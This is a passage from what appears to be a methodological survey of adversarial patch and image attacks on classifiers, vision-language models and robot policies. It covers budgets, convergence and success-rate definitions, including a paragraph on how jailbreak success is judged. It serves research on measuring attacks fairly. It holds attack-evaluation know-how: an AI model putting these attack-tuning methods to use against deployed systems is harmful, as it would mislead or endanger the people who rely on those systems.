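| 7% | Not tested | 87.3% / 90.2% |
| 10% | Not tested | 95.0% / 97.6% |

At 5% of the image, the deformable patch has its largest lead in the targeted attack and almost none in the untargeted one. A paper that reported only one of these attacks at that size could make shape look decisive or irrelevant. Comparing results across sizes avoids this, but the researcher has to optimise every attack again at each size. By linear interpolation between the exact areas, an untargeted square needs about 2.1% of the image to succeed 90% of the time, and the deformable patch needs about 1.5%.

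Running each attack with the size, shape and pixel range its designers intended shows how dangerous it is to a particular model under the attack's own assumptions, which may be what someone defending a system cares about. These native runs can't show which optimisation method is better, because the other settings differ too. They are most useful beside a matched comparison. If a baseline does well in its native form but poorly after matching, its optimiser was working, and the researcher should check which of the imposed limits caused the drop.

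## Matching the effort spent on optimising each patch

Two patches can match in size, shape, position and pixel range but take very different amounts of work to make. For example, Li and Ji gave LaVAN 50 iterations, while its original paper allowed 10,000. A fair comparison also needs a rule for the optimisation budget, which is everything a researcher spends to produce a patch.

### Counting the work

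The basic unit of effort is a pass through a model. A forward pass turns an image into scores, and a backward pass computes how the loss changes with each pixel. *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* (2025) describes a gradient attack of T steps as T passes through the model, each with a forward and a backward part. An attacker who sees only outputs can't run backward passes on the victim, so effort is measured in queries, the number of images submitted. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a framework for comparing gradient attacks, uses "queries" more broadly, counting both forward and backward passes.

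Many patch attacks need more than one pass of each kind per iteration. For a white-box patch, the total is roughly

passes = R · T · M · (2E + P)

R is the number of runs, counting restarts from new starting patches, and T is the number of iterations per run. M is the number of models that the attacker optimises against together. E is the number of images that each iteration averages over, whether these are different training images or random transformations of one image. P is the number of candidate positions tried per iteration. Each image needs a forward and a backward pass, but a candidate position needs only a forward pass. For attacks on a single model, the formula gives these counts:

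| Attack | Runs | Iterations | Images per iteration | Candidate positions | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked PGD | 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Masked PGD with a position search | 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 4 | 6,000 |
| Masked PGD with five transformations and one restart | 2 | 1,000 | 5 | 0 | 20,000 |

A paper could describe all three attacks as running for 1,000 iterations, although the last costs ten times as much as the first.

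Attacks that run for the same number of steps can use very different amounts of compute. In *Beyond Random Starts*, Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran two whole-image attacks on vision-language models for 300 steps each. PRAFAttack used 57 TFLOPs (trillion arithmetic operations) per image. M-Attack-V2 used 1,366, or 24 times as much, because each step processes ten crops of the image and three target images. PRAFAttack was also more successful.

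Pass counts can be a misleading measure of effort when a pass takes more compute on one model than on another. In *A Neuro-Inspired Autoencoding Defense Against Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), a backward pass through the defended model takes 5.4 times as much compute as one through the comparison models. The 800 passes used to attack the defended model therefore took about as much compute as 4,300 passes on the comparison models, which received 5,000.

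Some work comes before the attack on any test image, including collecting training images, training a generator or a surrogate model, and tuning hyperparameters such as the step size. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) records this set-up work separately, as a number of steps and the forward and backward passes that each step needs. Tuning alone can take more passes than the attack. If a researcher tries 20 settings of the 20,000-pass attack on 100 images, tuning takes 40 million passes, while the final attack on 1,000 test images takes 20 million.

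A researcher can measure most of this automatically. Cinà and colleagues wrap the model in code that counts every forward and backward pass, including those used for restarts and the attack's internal tuning, and stops the attack when it reaches the limit. This requires no changes to the attack. The code also keeps the best result found so far, because many implementations return the last one, which may be worse.

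### Sparse-RS and a shared query limit

Croce and colleagues compared several patch attacks under the same query limit, using their framework, Sparse-RS. Patch-RS is the version for patches, and its random search runs as follows:

1. Fill a patch with randomly placed squares of extreme colours, such as pure red or white, and paste it into the image.
2. Propose one change. Usually this recolours a random square inside the patch. Every fifth proposal moves the patch instead, or every tenth in a targeted attack.
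3. Query the classifier with the changed image and compute the loss.
4. Keep the change if the loss has fallen, and undo it otherwise.
5. Repeat until the attack succeeds or reaches the query limit.

For an untargeted attack, the loss is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. If the correct class scores 8 and the runner-up 5, the loss is 3. A change to the patch that moves the scores to 7.5 and 5.2 lowers the loss to 2.3, so the attack keeps the change. The classifier mislabels the image once the loss falls below zero.

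The search starts with large changes to find a promising patch quickly, then makes smaller ones to refine it. In a 20×20 patch, the first recoloured squares are about 13 pixels wide, and the last changes affect one colour channel of one pixel. The maximum distance the patch can move also shrinks, from three quarters of the image's width to zero.

The baselines included PatchAttack, the reinforcement-learning attack by Yang and colleagues, restricted to a single patch, and LOAP, the location-optimised form of masked PGD. Croce and colleagues ran LOAP without access to the model's gradients by estimating them from queries. The adapted attack tries adding a random pattern to the patch and subtracting the same pattern from the original patch, then compares the two losses to see which direction helps. Each step uses ten queries to test five patterns and one to test a new position, so 10,000 queries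 allow only 909 steps.

They also tested two versions of their own framework that change the patch with existing methods, SignHunter and Square Attack. The untargeted patches measured 20×20 pixels (0.8% of the image) with a limit of 10,000 queries per image, and the targeted ones 40×40 (3.2%) with a limit of 50,000. The table gives success rates over 500 ImageNet images:

| Attack | VGG, untargeted | ResNet, untargeted | VGG, targeted | ResNet, targeted |
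|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchAttack, one patch | 46.1% | 49.0% | 5.1% | 6.0% |
| LOAP, estimated gradients | 55.1% | 40.6% | 23.9% | 18.4% |
| Sparse-RS with SignHunter | 82.6% | 75.3% | 63.6% | 48.6% |
| Sparse-RS with Square Attack | 85.6% | 78.5% | 70.9% | 53.7% |
| Patch-RS | 87.8% | 79.5% | 72.7% | 55.6% |
| LOAP, true gradients (white-box) | 98.3% | 82.2% | 99.4% | 94.8% |

Patch-RS beats both older black-box attacks by at least 30 percentage points in every column. It leads the version with Square Attack by at most 2.2 points, and on ResNet the lead is about as large as the variation between random seeds. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the shared framework rather than the new way of changing the patch.

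The attacks had the same query limit but used different numbers of queries. PatchAttack has an early-stopping rule, and its median targeted run on VGG ended after 34,000 of the 50,000 queries, even though only 5.1% of the attacks succeeded. Most failed runs therefore left queries unused. Restarting the attack would have used the remaining queries but probably wouldn't have closed the 68-point gap. The limit of one patch probably lowered PatchAttack's success rate more, since the attack reached over 99% in its own paper with up to ten squares.

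Sparse-RS also uses "query" in two senses. For universal patches, the budget is 100,000 queries, but each query evaluates the patch on a batch of 30 training images, so one patch takes three million image evaluations. The query-based baselines used the same batches, so comparing them with Patch-RS is still fair. Under this limit, Patch-RS reached the target on 70.8% of images with VGG, and the better of two gradient-estimation attacks reached it on 45.8%. A comparison between universal and per-image patches should count all three million evaluations. A per-image targeted attack on VGG took 22,912 queries on average, so the universal patch needs fewer evaluations in total only after about 130 images.

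### Success rates without a query limit

Published success rates for black-box attacks often don't include a limit on queries. Mahmood and Rathbun (2021), in *Back in Black*, surveyed 20 such attacks and checked which of three conditions each paper required for success: a wrong label, a fixed number of queries, and a maximum distance from the original image. They argue that two success rates are comparable only when the attacks had to meet the same conditions. By their classification, only five of the 20 attacks had to succeed within a query limit, and only two had to meet all three conditions.

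As an example, they compare Square Attack, with a success rate of 92.2% on Inception v3, and ZO-ADMM, with 100%. ZO-ADMM looks stronger, but its rate includes any image that changes the label, however far it is from the original, while Square Attack had to stay within a fixed distance. (Their results table lists ZO-ADMM at 98% rather than 100%.)

In this scheme, PatchAttack only has to produce a wrong label to succeed. Mahmood and Rathbun describe its success rate of over 99% as extremely high. But a distance limit suits whole-image noise better than a classic patch, which should have an area limit instead. Such conditions matter a lot. Croce and colleagues found that PatchAttack's targeted success rate on a ResNet was 6.0% with 50,000 queries and one patch covering 3.2% of the image.

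The survey also found that transfer attacks had lower success rates than the best query-based ones. On CIFAR-10, a transfer attack reached 74% and a query-based hard-label attack reached 99.8%. The size of this gap is only a rough guide, because the numbers come from different papers and the transfer attacks assume different amounts of training data. Still, transfer attacks plausibly do worse, because only query-based attacks can use the victim model's responses to correct their mistakes.

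### The starting point

Gradient attacks usually start from random noise, which contains no information about the image or the target. Shahgir and colleagues tested whether a more informed starting point helps. They trained a generator, SPARK, that takes a source image and a target image and outputs a perturbation meant to make a vision-language model describe the source as the target. Existing attacks then continue from that perturbation.

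One comparison ran three attacks for 300 steps on 1,000 pairs of ImageNet images and averaged the success rates over six open vision-language models. All three attacks optimised against the same three image encoders. An attack counted as successful if a language model judged the victim model's captions for the attacked and target images sufficiently similar.

| Attack | Random start | SPARK start |
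|---|---|---|
| M-Attack-V2 | 50.5% | 65.8% |
| MPCAttack | 48.5% | 59.9% |
| PRAFAttack | 61.6% | 69.0% |

M-Attack-V2 scores 65.8% when it starts from SPARK, overtaking PRAFAttack with a random start, which scores 61.6%. A paper that compared only these two versions could present M-Attack-V2 as the stronger attack, but PRAFAttack leads again when both start from SPARK.

The starting point also uses part of the rival's method. Shahgir and colleagues trained SPARK with a loss adapted from PRAFAttack, and SPARK's output alone succeeded on 53.4% of pairs, more than M-Attack-V2 did after 300 steps from noise. The 65.8% is therefore the result of combining two attacks.

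SPARK also improved a stronger, five-encoder version of PRAFAttack. Against GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, all commercial models current in 2026, it raised average success on the same 1,000 pairs from 48.8% to 53.2%.

These attacks alter the whole image by at most 16/255 per pixel, so the results don't establish how much a learned start would help a patch. The results are still relevant to patches because masked PGD and similar attacks also improve a starting pattern step by step and may run out of steps before they find a good one. The pixels in a classic patch can change much more, so the start could matter more, because the best pattern may be further from it, or less, because the attack can overwrite it.

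There is little direct evidence on how much the starting pattern matters for patches. When Croce and colleagues filled the starting patch with random squares instead of vertical stripes, the success rate rose from 85.6% to 87.1% on VGG and from 78.5% to 78.9% on ResNet. Neither pattern used information about the image, so a learned start might raise success further, though it would probably need to be trained specifically for patches. When Shahgir and colleagues scaled or clipped SPARK's output to a bound of 8/255, it succeeded on at most 5.3% of pairs, while a generator trained for that bound reached 22.1%.

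The safest way to compare patches is to give every attack the same choice of initialisations. If a new attack includes its own initialisation, running the baseline from that one and the new attack from a random one shows how much of the new attack's advantage comes from the initialisation.

### Signs that a baseline stopped too early

An attack has converged when more optimisation no longer improves its result. The simplest check is to double the number of steps. When Shahgir and colleagues doubled PRAFAttack's 300 steps, success from a random start rose from 61.6% to 66.8%, so the attack had not converged. With SPARK's start, success rose only from 69.0% to 70.2%. The advantage of SPARK's start fell from 7.4 points to 3.4, so more than half of the original gap came from stopping the random-start attack early.

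A flat curve is weaker evidence, since an attack can also stop improving because it is stuck. Restarts help tell the difference. Suppose an attack succeeds on half of the images in every run. If it is always the same half, five runs still give 50%. If each image has an independent 50% chance in each run, at least one of the five runs succeeds on 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%, of images. A large gain from restarts shows that the outcome of a single run depends heavily on luck. The researcher should then include restarts in the baseline and count them in its budget, or test whether one longer run with the same number of passes works better.

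Universal patches can vary just as much between runs. Croce and colleagues made each universal patch three times with different random seeds. For the target class "polecat" on VGG, Patch-RS succeeded on 47.1% of images on average, with a standard deviation of 32.3 percentage points. A single run could make such an attack look excellent or useless. An attacker could make several patches and keep the one that does best on separate validation images, so researchers can do the same for a baseline.

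Another warning sign is a baseline that does much worse than in its own paper. The cause may be a stricter setting, as with PatchAttack's single patch, or a fault in the code. Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks and found that different versions of the same attack could give significantly different results. They also found five programming errors, some of which kept attacks from finishing properly. Before changing a baseline's settings, a researcher can check the implementation by reproducing one published result under the original conditions. If that works, the later drop comes from the new conditions.

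An attack's budget can also be too small in several settings at once. *A Neuro-Inspired Autoencoding Defense Against Adversarial Perturbations* raised each of three attack settings in turn while holding the others fixed, and the defended model's accuracy barely fell. A patch study can do the same with steps, restarts and transformations. It should also vary the step size, because an attack whose steps are too small may appear to have converged when it is still improving slowly.

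### Equal cost or each attack at its best

Researchers disagree about how to set the budget when attacks work differently. Cinà and colleagues argue for one cap on forward and backward passes, because otherwise an attack could win just by using more computation. Giving each attack the same number of iterations doesn't solve this problem, as the counts for masked PGD show.

The argument for matching running time instead is that an attacker picks whatever works best in the time available, as Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) point out in *SoK*, a study of how researchers evaluate black-box attacks. Evaluations of transfer attacks usually fix the number of iterations, which cuts off attacks with fast iterations early. When the team fixed the running time, some attacks completed more iterations and reached notably higher success rates. However, running time depends on hardware and code quality,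 so a time limit is harder to reproduce than a count of passes.

Comparisons can also be unfair when attacks have different access to the victim. Suya and colleagues found papers that gave the new attack more information than the baselines. In one case, Suya and colleagues let an older query-based attack use surrogate models, as the new attack already did, and the paper's claim that its attack was better no longer held. If a new patch attack uses a surrogate encoder, a query-based baseline should therefore have one too, provided there is a sensible way to use it.

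A cap on passes can't make attacks with different kinds of access comparable. In the Sparse-RS tests, white-box LOAP ran for 1,000 iterations, each with one forward pass, one backward pass and four trial positions, or about 6,000 passes. On VGG it succeeded more often than Patch-RS did with up to 10,000 queries. LOAP is the better attack by pass count, but an attacker without access to gradients can't run it. The universal transfer attack in the same paper made its patch without querying the victim, but it ran 1,000 iterations over 200 images on a surrogate model, which took 200,000 forward and 200,000 backward passes. A pass on one's own computer uses a little electricity, while a query to a commercial model costs money and may draw attention. Adding the two together gives a number with no clear meaning, so a table should have separate columns for victim queries, surrogate passes and set-up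 effort.

Matching the effort spent on each attack is the better rule when claiming that one optimiser is more efficient than another with the same access. When measuring how vulnerable a model is, each attack should run until it converges, since a weak result from a short run would make the model look safer than it is. Unequal budgets don't undermine a comparison if the baseline gets the larger budget and still does worse. In tests with 50 scattered pixels, Croce and colleagues allowed an older attack, CornerSearch, 600,000 queries and their own attack 10,000. CornerSearch raised VGG's error to 82.0%, while their attack raised it to 98.2%. They ran CornerSearch on only 100 images because of the computation it required, but the gap is too large for sampling error to explain.

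### Plotting success against budget

A curve of success against budget answers both kinds of question. The SPARK results for PRAFAttack give four points on such a curve. The costs assume that every step costs the same and exclude the training of the generator:

| Steps | Approximate TFLOPs per image | Random start | SPARK start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | Not tested | 53.4% |
| 50 | 10 | Not given | 63.4% |
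| 300 | 57 | 61.6% | 69.0% |
| 600 | 114 | 66.8% | 70.2% |

Each row compares the two attacks after the same number of steps. The columns show how many steps each attack needs to reach a given success rate. The SPARK start passes 63% after 50 steps, while the random start has not reached 62% after 300. The last row comes closest to each attack's best success rate, although the random start's rate is still rising. If two curves cross, neither attack is better overall, and the paper should give the number of steps at which the order changes.

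For query-based patches, the median number of queries gives similar information if each failed attack is counted as using the full query limit. On VGG, untargeted Patch-RS succeeded on half of the images within about 429 queries, while LOAP with estimated gradients needed about 7,230. Averaging over only the successful attacks would be misleading, because an attack that succeeds only on easy images would look fast.

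An attack whose schedule depends on the query limit needs a separate run for each budget. Patch-RS makes smaller changes to the patch as it runs, and it scales this schedule to the number of queries allowed. After 1,000 queries of a 10,000-query run, it is still making fairly large changes, while a run limited to 1,000 has already finished refining the patch. The longer run's success rate at 1,000 queries would therefore probably underestimate what the attack can do with that budget.

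Set-up compute shifts a curve to the right by an amount that depends on how many images share it. Training SPARK took 13.1 million TFLOPs. Spread over 1,000 images, that adds 13,100 TFLOPs to each, or 230 times the compute of a full PRAFAttack run, but over a million images it adds only 13 TFLOPs to each. If 50 steps starting from SPARK's output replace 300 starting from noise, the compute saved matches the training compute after roughly 280,000 images. For the version with five encoders, which uses more compute, Shahgir and colleagues put this number at about 22,000.

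## Measuring attack success on labels, text and actions

Two researchers who run the same experiment with equal patches and budgets can still publish very different numbers, because "attack success" has several definitions. For a classifier, the definitions differ in which wrong labels count and which images belong in the denominator. For a vision-language model, researchers must also decide whether a free-form answer matches the target. For a robot, a task that takes twice as long may or may not count as damage.

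### Success formulas for classifiers

Take N test images. Let y_i be the correct label of image i, a_i the classifier's prediction without the patch, b_i its prediction with the patch, and t the attacker's target class. The notation 1[…] equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false. The common measures are:

- Clean accuracy: C = (1/N) Σ 1[a_i = y_i]
- Robust accuracy: R = (1/N) Σ 1[b_i = y_i]
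- Accuracy drop: C − R, in percentage points
- Untargeted ASR: 1 − R
- Targeted ASR: S = (1/N) Σ 1[b_i = t]
- Clean-conditioned untargeted ASR: U = Σ 1[a_i = y_i and b_i ≠ y_i] / Σ 1[a_i = y_i]
- Clean-conditioned targeted ASR: V = Σ 1[a_i ≠ t and b_i = t] / Σ 1[a_i ≠ t]

A patch that changes no predictions still has an untargeted ASR of 1 − C, which is 40% for a classifier with 60% clean accuracy. Clean conditioning removes these errors, because U includes only images that the classifier got right without the patch. V excludes images that the classifier had already assigned to the target class.

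Many papers publish only C and R, which don't determine U but do give a lower bound. Let B be the share of all images that the classifier gets right both with and without the patch. Then

U = (C − B) / C = 1 − B/C

B ≤ R, so U ≥ 1 − R/C

The second line holds because every image the classifier gets right both with and without the patch counts toward R. This lower bound is below U when the patch corrects some mistakes. Suppose a classifier gets 8 of 10 images right, and the patch makes it fail on 4 of those 8 but corrects one of its earlier errors. Then R and U are both 50%, but the lower bound is 37.5%. The classifier gets a share 1 − R of all images wrong with the patch, which also gives an upper bound, U ≤ (1 − R)/C. A researcher who has the prediction for each image can compute U directly.

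### One experiment, several success rates

In *ImageNet-Patch*, Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022) published ten ready-made patches for testing classifiers. They optimised each 50×50-pixel patch for a different target class, jointly on AlexNet, ResNet18 and SqueezeNet. They then pasted each patch onto the same 5,000 ImageNet images with random rotations and shifts, and tested 127 classifiers on the patched images. Testing a new classifier this way needs only forward passes, but for any classifier other than the original three, the results measure only how well the patches transfer.

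These are six of the 15 classifiers for which they give detailed results. The accuracy drop and 1 − R/C follow from the first two columns:

| Classifier | C | R | Drop (points) | 1 − R/C | Targeted ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet (used to make the patches) | 58.0% | 9.4% | 48.6 | 83.8% | 61.0% |
| AlexNet (used to make the patches) | 56.2% | 11.3% | 44.9 | 79.9% | 25.6% |
| Inception v3 | 69.6% | 41.2% | 28.4 | 40.8% | 10.6% |
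| MobileNet | 73.7% | 54.1% | 19.6 | 26.6% | 1.7% |
| ResNet-50 by Wong et al. | 53.5% | 38.5% | 15.0 | 28.0% | 0.3% |
| Yalniz et al., second model | 83.8% | 77.4% | 6.4 | 7.6% | 0.8% |

A 45.9% error rate, a 19.6-point drop in accuracy and a 1.7% success rate all correctly describe the MobileNet result. The error rate includes the 26.3% of images that MobileNet got wrong without a patch, and the success rate leaves out errors in which the model predicted a class other than the target.

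The choice of measure can also change which classifier looks safer. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 by Wong et al. looks much safer than MobileNet by targeted ASR, since MobileNet predicted the target class almost six times as often. It also looks safer by accuracy drop. But it looks slightly weaker by 1 − R/C, and much weaker by plain error rate (61.5% against 45.9%), mostly because it makes more mistakes on clean images. The order by U is uncertain because 1 − R/C is only a lower bound on U, which could be as high as 62.3% for MobileNet and 100% for the ResNet-50. Pintor and colleagues conclude that patches still cause errors in adversarially trained models but rarely the error the attacker wants, which a single column of the table would not show.

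Their targeted ASR covers all test images, including those that show the target class. If the 5,000 images are spread evenly over ImageNet's 1,000 classes, five of them show the target, and a perfect classifier that ignored the patch would still score 0.1%. That 0.1% hardly matters for SqueezeNet, but it could make up a third of the 0.3% for the model by Wong et al. Using V instead would remove the problem.

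Counting more of the classifier's guesses makes a targeted attack look stronger and an untargeted one look weaker. Pintor and colleagues computed each measure using the classifier's one, five and ten highest-scoring classes. MobileNet's targeted ASR rises from 1.7% with one guess to 8.3% with five and 14.1% with ten. Its error rate falls from 45.9% with one guess to 23.6% with five, because a prediction now counts as an error only if the correct class drops out of the top five.

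Pintor and colleagues repeated the large test with random patches. Across the 127 classifiers, accuracy with a random patch was close to a linear function of clean accuracy. The correlation was weaker with the optimised patches. Adversarially trained models in particular kept more accuracy than the line predicted, so the model by Wong et al. looks better on this comparison than on 1 − R/C. These results appear only in plots, so it isn't possible to work out how much of MobileNet's 19.6-point drop a random patch would also have caused. It may be a large part, because the centre of each patch stayed within 68 pixels of the image's centre in each direction, where the main object usually is.

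### Scoring a text answer

A vision-language model can express the same answer in many ways, so the researcher needs a rule for deciding which answers count. Imagine a photograph of a green traffic light with a patch beside it. The user asks what colour the light is, and the attacker wants the answer "The light is red." Each of the four common rules can score an answer wrongly:

- Exact match requires the model to give the target sentence word for word. The answer "It's red" counts as a failure, although the attacker got what they wanted. A looser version accepts any answer that contains the target sentence, but it also accepts "I don't think the light is red."
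- Keyword match looks for important words from the target, here "red". The answer "The light is green, and there is a red sticker next to it" counts as a success, although the model described the scene correctly.
- Embedding similarity compares the answer with the target as lists of numbers. "The light is green" differs from the target in one word and usually gets a high score, although it means the opposite for a driver.
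- A language model acting as a judge reads the answer and rates how well it matches the target. It can recognise paraphrases and negation. But it may give half marks to "The light could be red or green", which becomes a success if the threshold is low.

Keyword matching is more likely to overcount successful attacks with visible patches than with whole-image noise, because a model may use the target word while accurately describing the patch.

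Judges also disagree. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) collects examples from research on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot comply with requests it should refuse. When a set of rules judged the answers, one jailbreak succeeded 24% of the time on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When ChatGPT judged them, the rates were 64% and 36%, which reversed the models' ranking. In another study, the judge marked answers as harmful when they contained only special markers, such as the end-of-text marker.

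Clean conditioning also works for text. The researcher asks the same question about the unpatched image and leaves out cases where the model already gives the target answer. This matters most for questions with few plausible answers, because a model that can't tell whether a shoe is black or blue will often give the attacker's answer without any attack.

### Why a mean similarity is not a success rate

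Papers often publish the average embedding similarity between the answers and the target, but this average doesn't determine the success rate, or even which attack succeeds more often. Suppose attack A scores 0.7 on all ten images, while attack B scores 1.0 on six and 0.25 on the other four. Both average 0.7. If an answer needs 0.8 to count as the target, A succeeds on 0% of the images and B on 60%. If it needs 0.6, A succeeds on 100% and B still on 60%.

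The zero point is another problem, because two unrelated captions usually have some similarity. Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models through Intermediate Projector Guidance*, measured it for their attack, IPGA. IPGA isn't a patch attack. It changes the whole image by up to 8/255 per pixel, using a component that passes image features to the language model in BLIP-2 and similar systems. The researchers chose a random caption as the target for each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs and compared it with what the model wrote. The scores are averages over five CLIP text encoders:

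| Victim | Clean image | MF-it | IPGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 0.476 | 0.751 | 0.827 |
| LLaVA | 0.447 | 0.667 | 0.708 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.430 | 0.610 | 0.631 |

IPGA scores 0.827, but a clean image already scores 0.476. The gain of 0.351 is a better measure of the attack's effect than the raw score. Neither number shows how many captions matched the target, so 0.827 doesn't mean that the attack succeeded 83% of the time.

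The mean similarity also depends on the encoder used to compute it. For clean images on BLIP-2, it ranges from 0.378 to 0.528 depending on the CLIP encoder. On LLaVA, an attack named Chain-of-Attack scores higher than MF-ii with four of the five encoders and lower with the fifth. Mean similarities from two papers are therefore comparable only if they were computed with the same encoder and the clean scores are similar.

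For questions about images, Cao and colleagues used a success rate together with a second measure. They asked each model two questions about every attacked image. One had a false answer that the attack was supposed to produce, and the other concerned something unrelated in the same image. The ASR is the share of targeted questions that got the false answer, and "CleanACC" is the share of unrelated questions that the model still answered correctly:

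| Attack on BLIP-2 | ASR | CleanACC |
|---|---|---|
| MF-it | 70.2% | 70.3% |
| Chain-of-Attack | 81.6% | 60.9% |
| IPGA | 83.0% | 80.6% |
| IPGA-R | 83.3% | 85.2% |

By ASR alone, Chain-of-Attack nearly matches IPGA. But it causes many more wrong answers to the unrelated questions, so it appears to disrupt the model's representation of the whole image rather than change one detail. A stricter measure would count an image only if the model gave the false answer to the targeted question and the correct answer to the unrelated one. From the table, IPGA must have achieved both on at least 83.0 + 80.6 − 100 = 63.6% of images, while Chain-of-Attack can't have achieved both on more than 60.9%. IPGA is therefore better at changing one answer without affecting the other.

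The table has no row for clean images, so it doesn't show how often BLIP-2 gets unrelated questions wrong or gives the false answer without an attack. IPGA-R, a version of the attack that tries to preserve unrelated content, might have caused most of the remaining 14.8% of errors or hardly any of them.

A patch study could use the same pair of questions, but the second, unrelated question should be about something the patch leaves visible. If the patch covers part of the object in that question, a wrong answer may only mean that the patch hid the object.

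### Keywords and a judge on the same answers

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, used four measures of success for their attack, M-Attack-V2, which is one of the whole-image attacks that Shahgir and colleagues started from SPARK. For the first, a language model rated how well each answer matched the target, and a rating above 0.3 counted as a success. The other three were keyword matching rates, based on a few keywords that people wrote for each target picture. These rates are the shares of images for which the answer matched at least a quarter, at least half, or all of the keywords.

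| Attack and victim | A quarter of keywords | Half | All | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack-V2 on o3 | 91% | 71% | 23% | 98% |
| M-Attack-V2 on Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 99% | 88% | 48% | 97% |
| M-Attack-V2 on GPT-6.1 Sol | 70% | 48% | 16% | 61% |
| AttackVLM on GPT-6 Astra | 14% | 7% | 0% | 2% |

The attack on o3 succeeds on 98% of images or on 23%, depending on the column. Which rate is relevant depends partly on the attacker's goal. If the target scene is a dog with a ball on a beach, an answer that mentions only the dog may be enough for an attacker who wants the model to report a dog, but not for one who wants it to describe that particular scene.

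The last row suggests how many matches happen by chance. AttackVLM barely works here according to the judge, yet its answers match a quarter of the keywords on 14% of images. With four keywords or fewer, one common word such as "man" is enough. A rate of 20% on the most lenient scale would be weak evidence that an attack works.

Combining measures is most useful when they disagree about which attack is stronger. On GPT-6 Astra, FOA-Attack succeeds 44% of the time according to the judge, and the original M-Attack 40%. M-Attack leads 34% to 31% when success requires matching half the keywords, but FOA-Attack leads again when it requires matching all of them. On Claude Sonnet 5.5, the judge puts the strongest version of M-Attack-V2 at 99% and MPCAttack at 98%, but MPCAttack matches all the keywords more often, 51% to 45%. These tests used only 100 pairs of images, so leads of one to six points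 may be due to chance and don't show a clear winner. On GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, M-Attack-V2 leads MPCAttack by at least 21 points on all four measures.

Some problems affect all four columns. GPT-6.1 Sol judged the answers for the current commercial models, including its own. Writing keywords by hand is also slow, so when Zhao and colleagues extended the test to 1,000 pairs, they had GPT-6 Astra write keywords for the 900 new targets. When they checked this on the original 100 targets, its keywords and the human-written ones led to the same decision on 87% to 93% of images, depending on the threshold. The overall rates differed by up to nine points, which is more than some of the gaps between attacks.

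M-Attack-V2 still came first in the larger test, but its lead over M-Attack on GPT-6 Luna shrank from 52 points to 29. Its success rate, as scored by the judge, fell from 76% to 61%, while M-Attack's rose from 24% to 32%. With 100 pairs, the paper's tables list M-Attack-V2's success rate on GPT-6 Luna as 58%, 72% or 76% under what appear to be the same settings. The commercial models used their default sampling, so their answers can vary between runs. Publishing the average over several runs would show how much of the difference comes from this variation.

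### Failed and delayed robot tasks

For a robot policy, the simplest ASR is the share of episodes in which the robot fails its task with the patch in view. Like 1 − R for a classifier, it includes tasks that would have failed without the patch. In the physical trials by Wang and colleagues (2026), the plain ASRs were 88% and 92%, while the equivalent of 1 − R/C gives 83% and 86%.

In these trials, the ratio is only the relative fall in the success rate. The proof for classifiers relies on comparing the same image with and without the patch. A researcher can restart a simulated episode from the same state, but two physical attempts never begin or unfold in exactly the same way, so the researcher can't identify which attempts would have succeeded without the patch and use them as the denominator.

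An attack may also slow the robot down without stopping it. Wang and colleagues' normalised score, nASR, gives a failed episode 1 and a completed one

max(0, T_attack − T_benign) / (T_max + 1 − T_benign)

T_attack and T_benign are the numbers of steps the robot takes with and without the patch, and T_max is the step limit. If a task normally takes 100 steps, takes 160 with the patch and has a limit of 220, the score is 60/121, or about 0.50. With a limit of 520, the same delay scores 60/421, or about 0.14. Scores from tasks with different step limits are therefore hard to compare. The formula also needs a completion time without the patch, which doesn't exist if the robot fails the unpatched task.

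Counting delay can change a comparison substantially. When the attacker saw only ten frames of LIBERO's Long tasks, the older attack UADA made 12.0% of episodes fail (its ASR), but its nASR, which also counts delay, was 73.3%. The episodes that still succeeded must have used about 70% of the available extra time on average. The new attack had an ASR of 71.0% and an nASR of 92.8%, so it leads UADA by 59 points on ASR but by only 19.5 on nASR.

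Whether ASR or nASR is better depends on the application, since a delay may be costly on an assembly line but unimportant in a kitchen. Neither measure captures physical danger, because both count an episode as one failure whether the arm stops moving or hits a person. Reporting both, as Wang and colleagues (2026) do, at least lets readers separate failures from delays.

### When success rates from different studies are comparable

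Chouldechova and colleagues treat an ASR as an estimate, based on a sample of tests, of the probability that an attack succeeds under defined conditions. They argue that two ASRs can be compared if the underlying probabilities are comparable (conceptual coherence) and each ASR measures its probability accurately (measurement validity). They developed this argument for jailbreaks, but almost all of it applies to patches.

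Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of the first requirement is a comparison in which Generation Exploitation succeeded on 89% of harmful prompts and an older attack, GCG, on 31%. Generation Exploitation sampled 392 answers to each prompt and used a scoring model to choose the most promising one, while GCG sampled only one answer per prompt. If each answer independently has a 1% chance of being harmful, the probability that at least one of 392 is harmful is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. The two percentages measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show which method is better. They also sampled 50 answers to each prompt with no jailbreak, and at least one answer counted as harmful for 83% of the prompts. In an earlier study of the same model, the best of 17 jailbreaks scored 88%, though with a slightly different judge.

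When a study tests a patch on the same image more than once, it can report the average success rate or count the image as a success if any attempt works. If a patch is tried at 50 positions and has an independent 5% chance of working at each, the average is 5%, but the chance that at least one position works is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Counting the best result across restarts, prompts or repeated VLM answers raises the success rate in the same way. This is reasonable if the attacker could really make that many attempts, for instance by moving a sticker until it works, but the baseline and an unoptimised patch then need the same number of tries.

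The definition of success has several parts, and a difference in any of them can make two patch results incomparable:

| Part of the definition | What it covers in a patch study | A difference that changes the result |
|---|---|---|
| Success rule | Labels, words or episodes that count | Target ranked first, or in the top five |
| Goals | Test images and target outputs | A "baseball" patch or a "volcano" patch |
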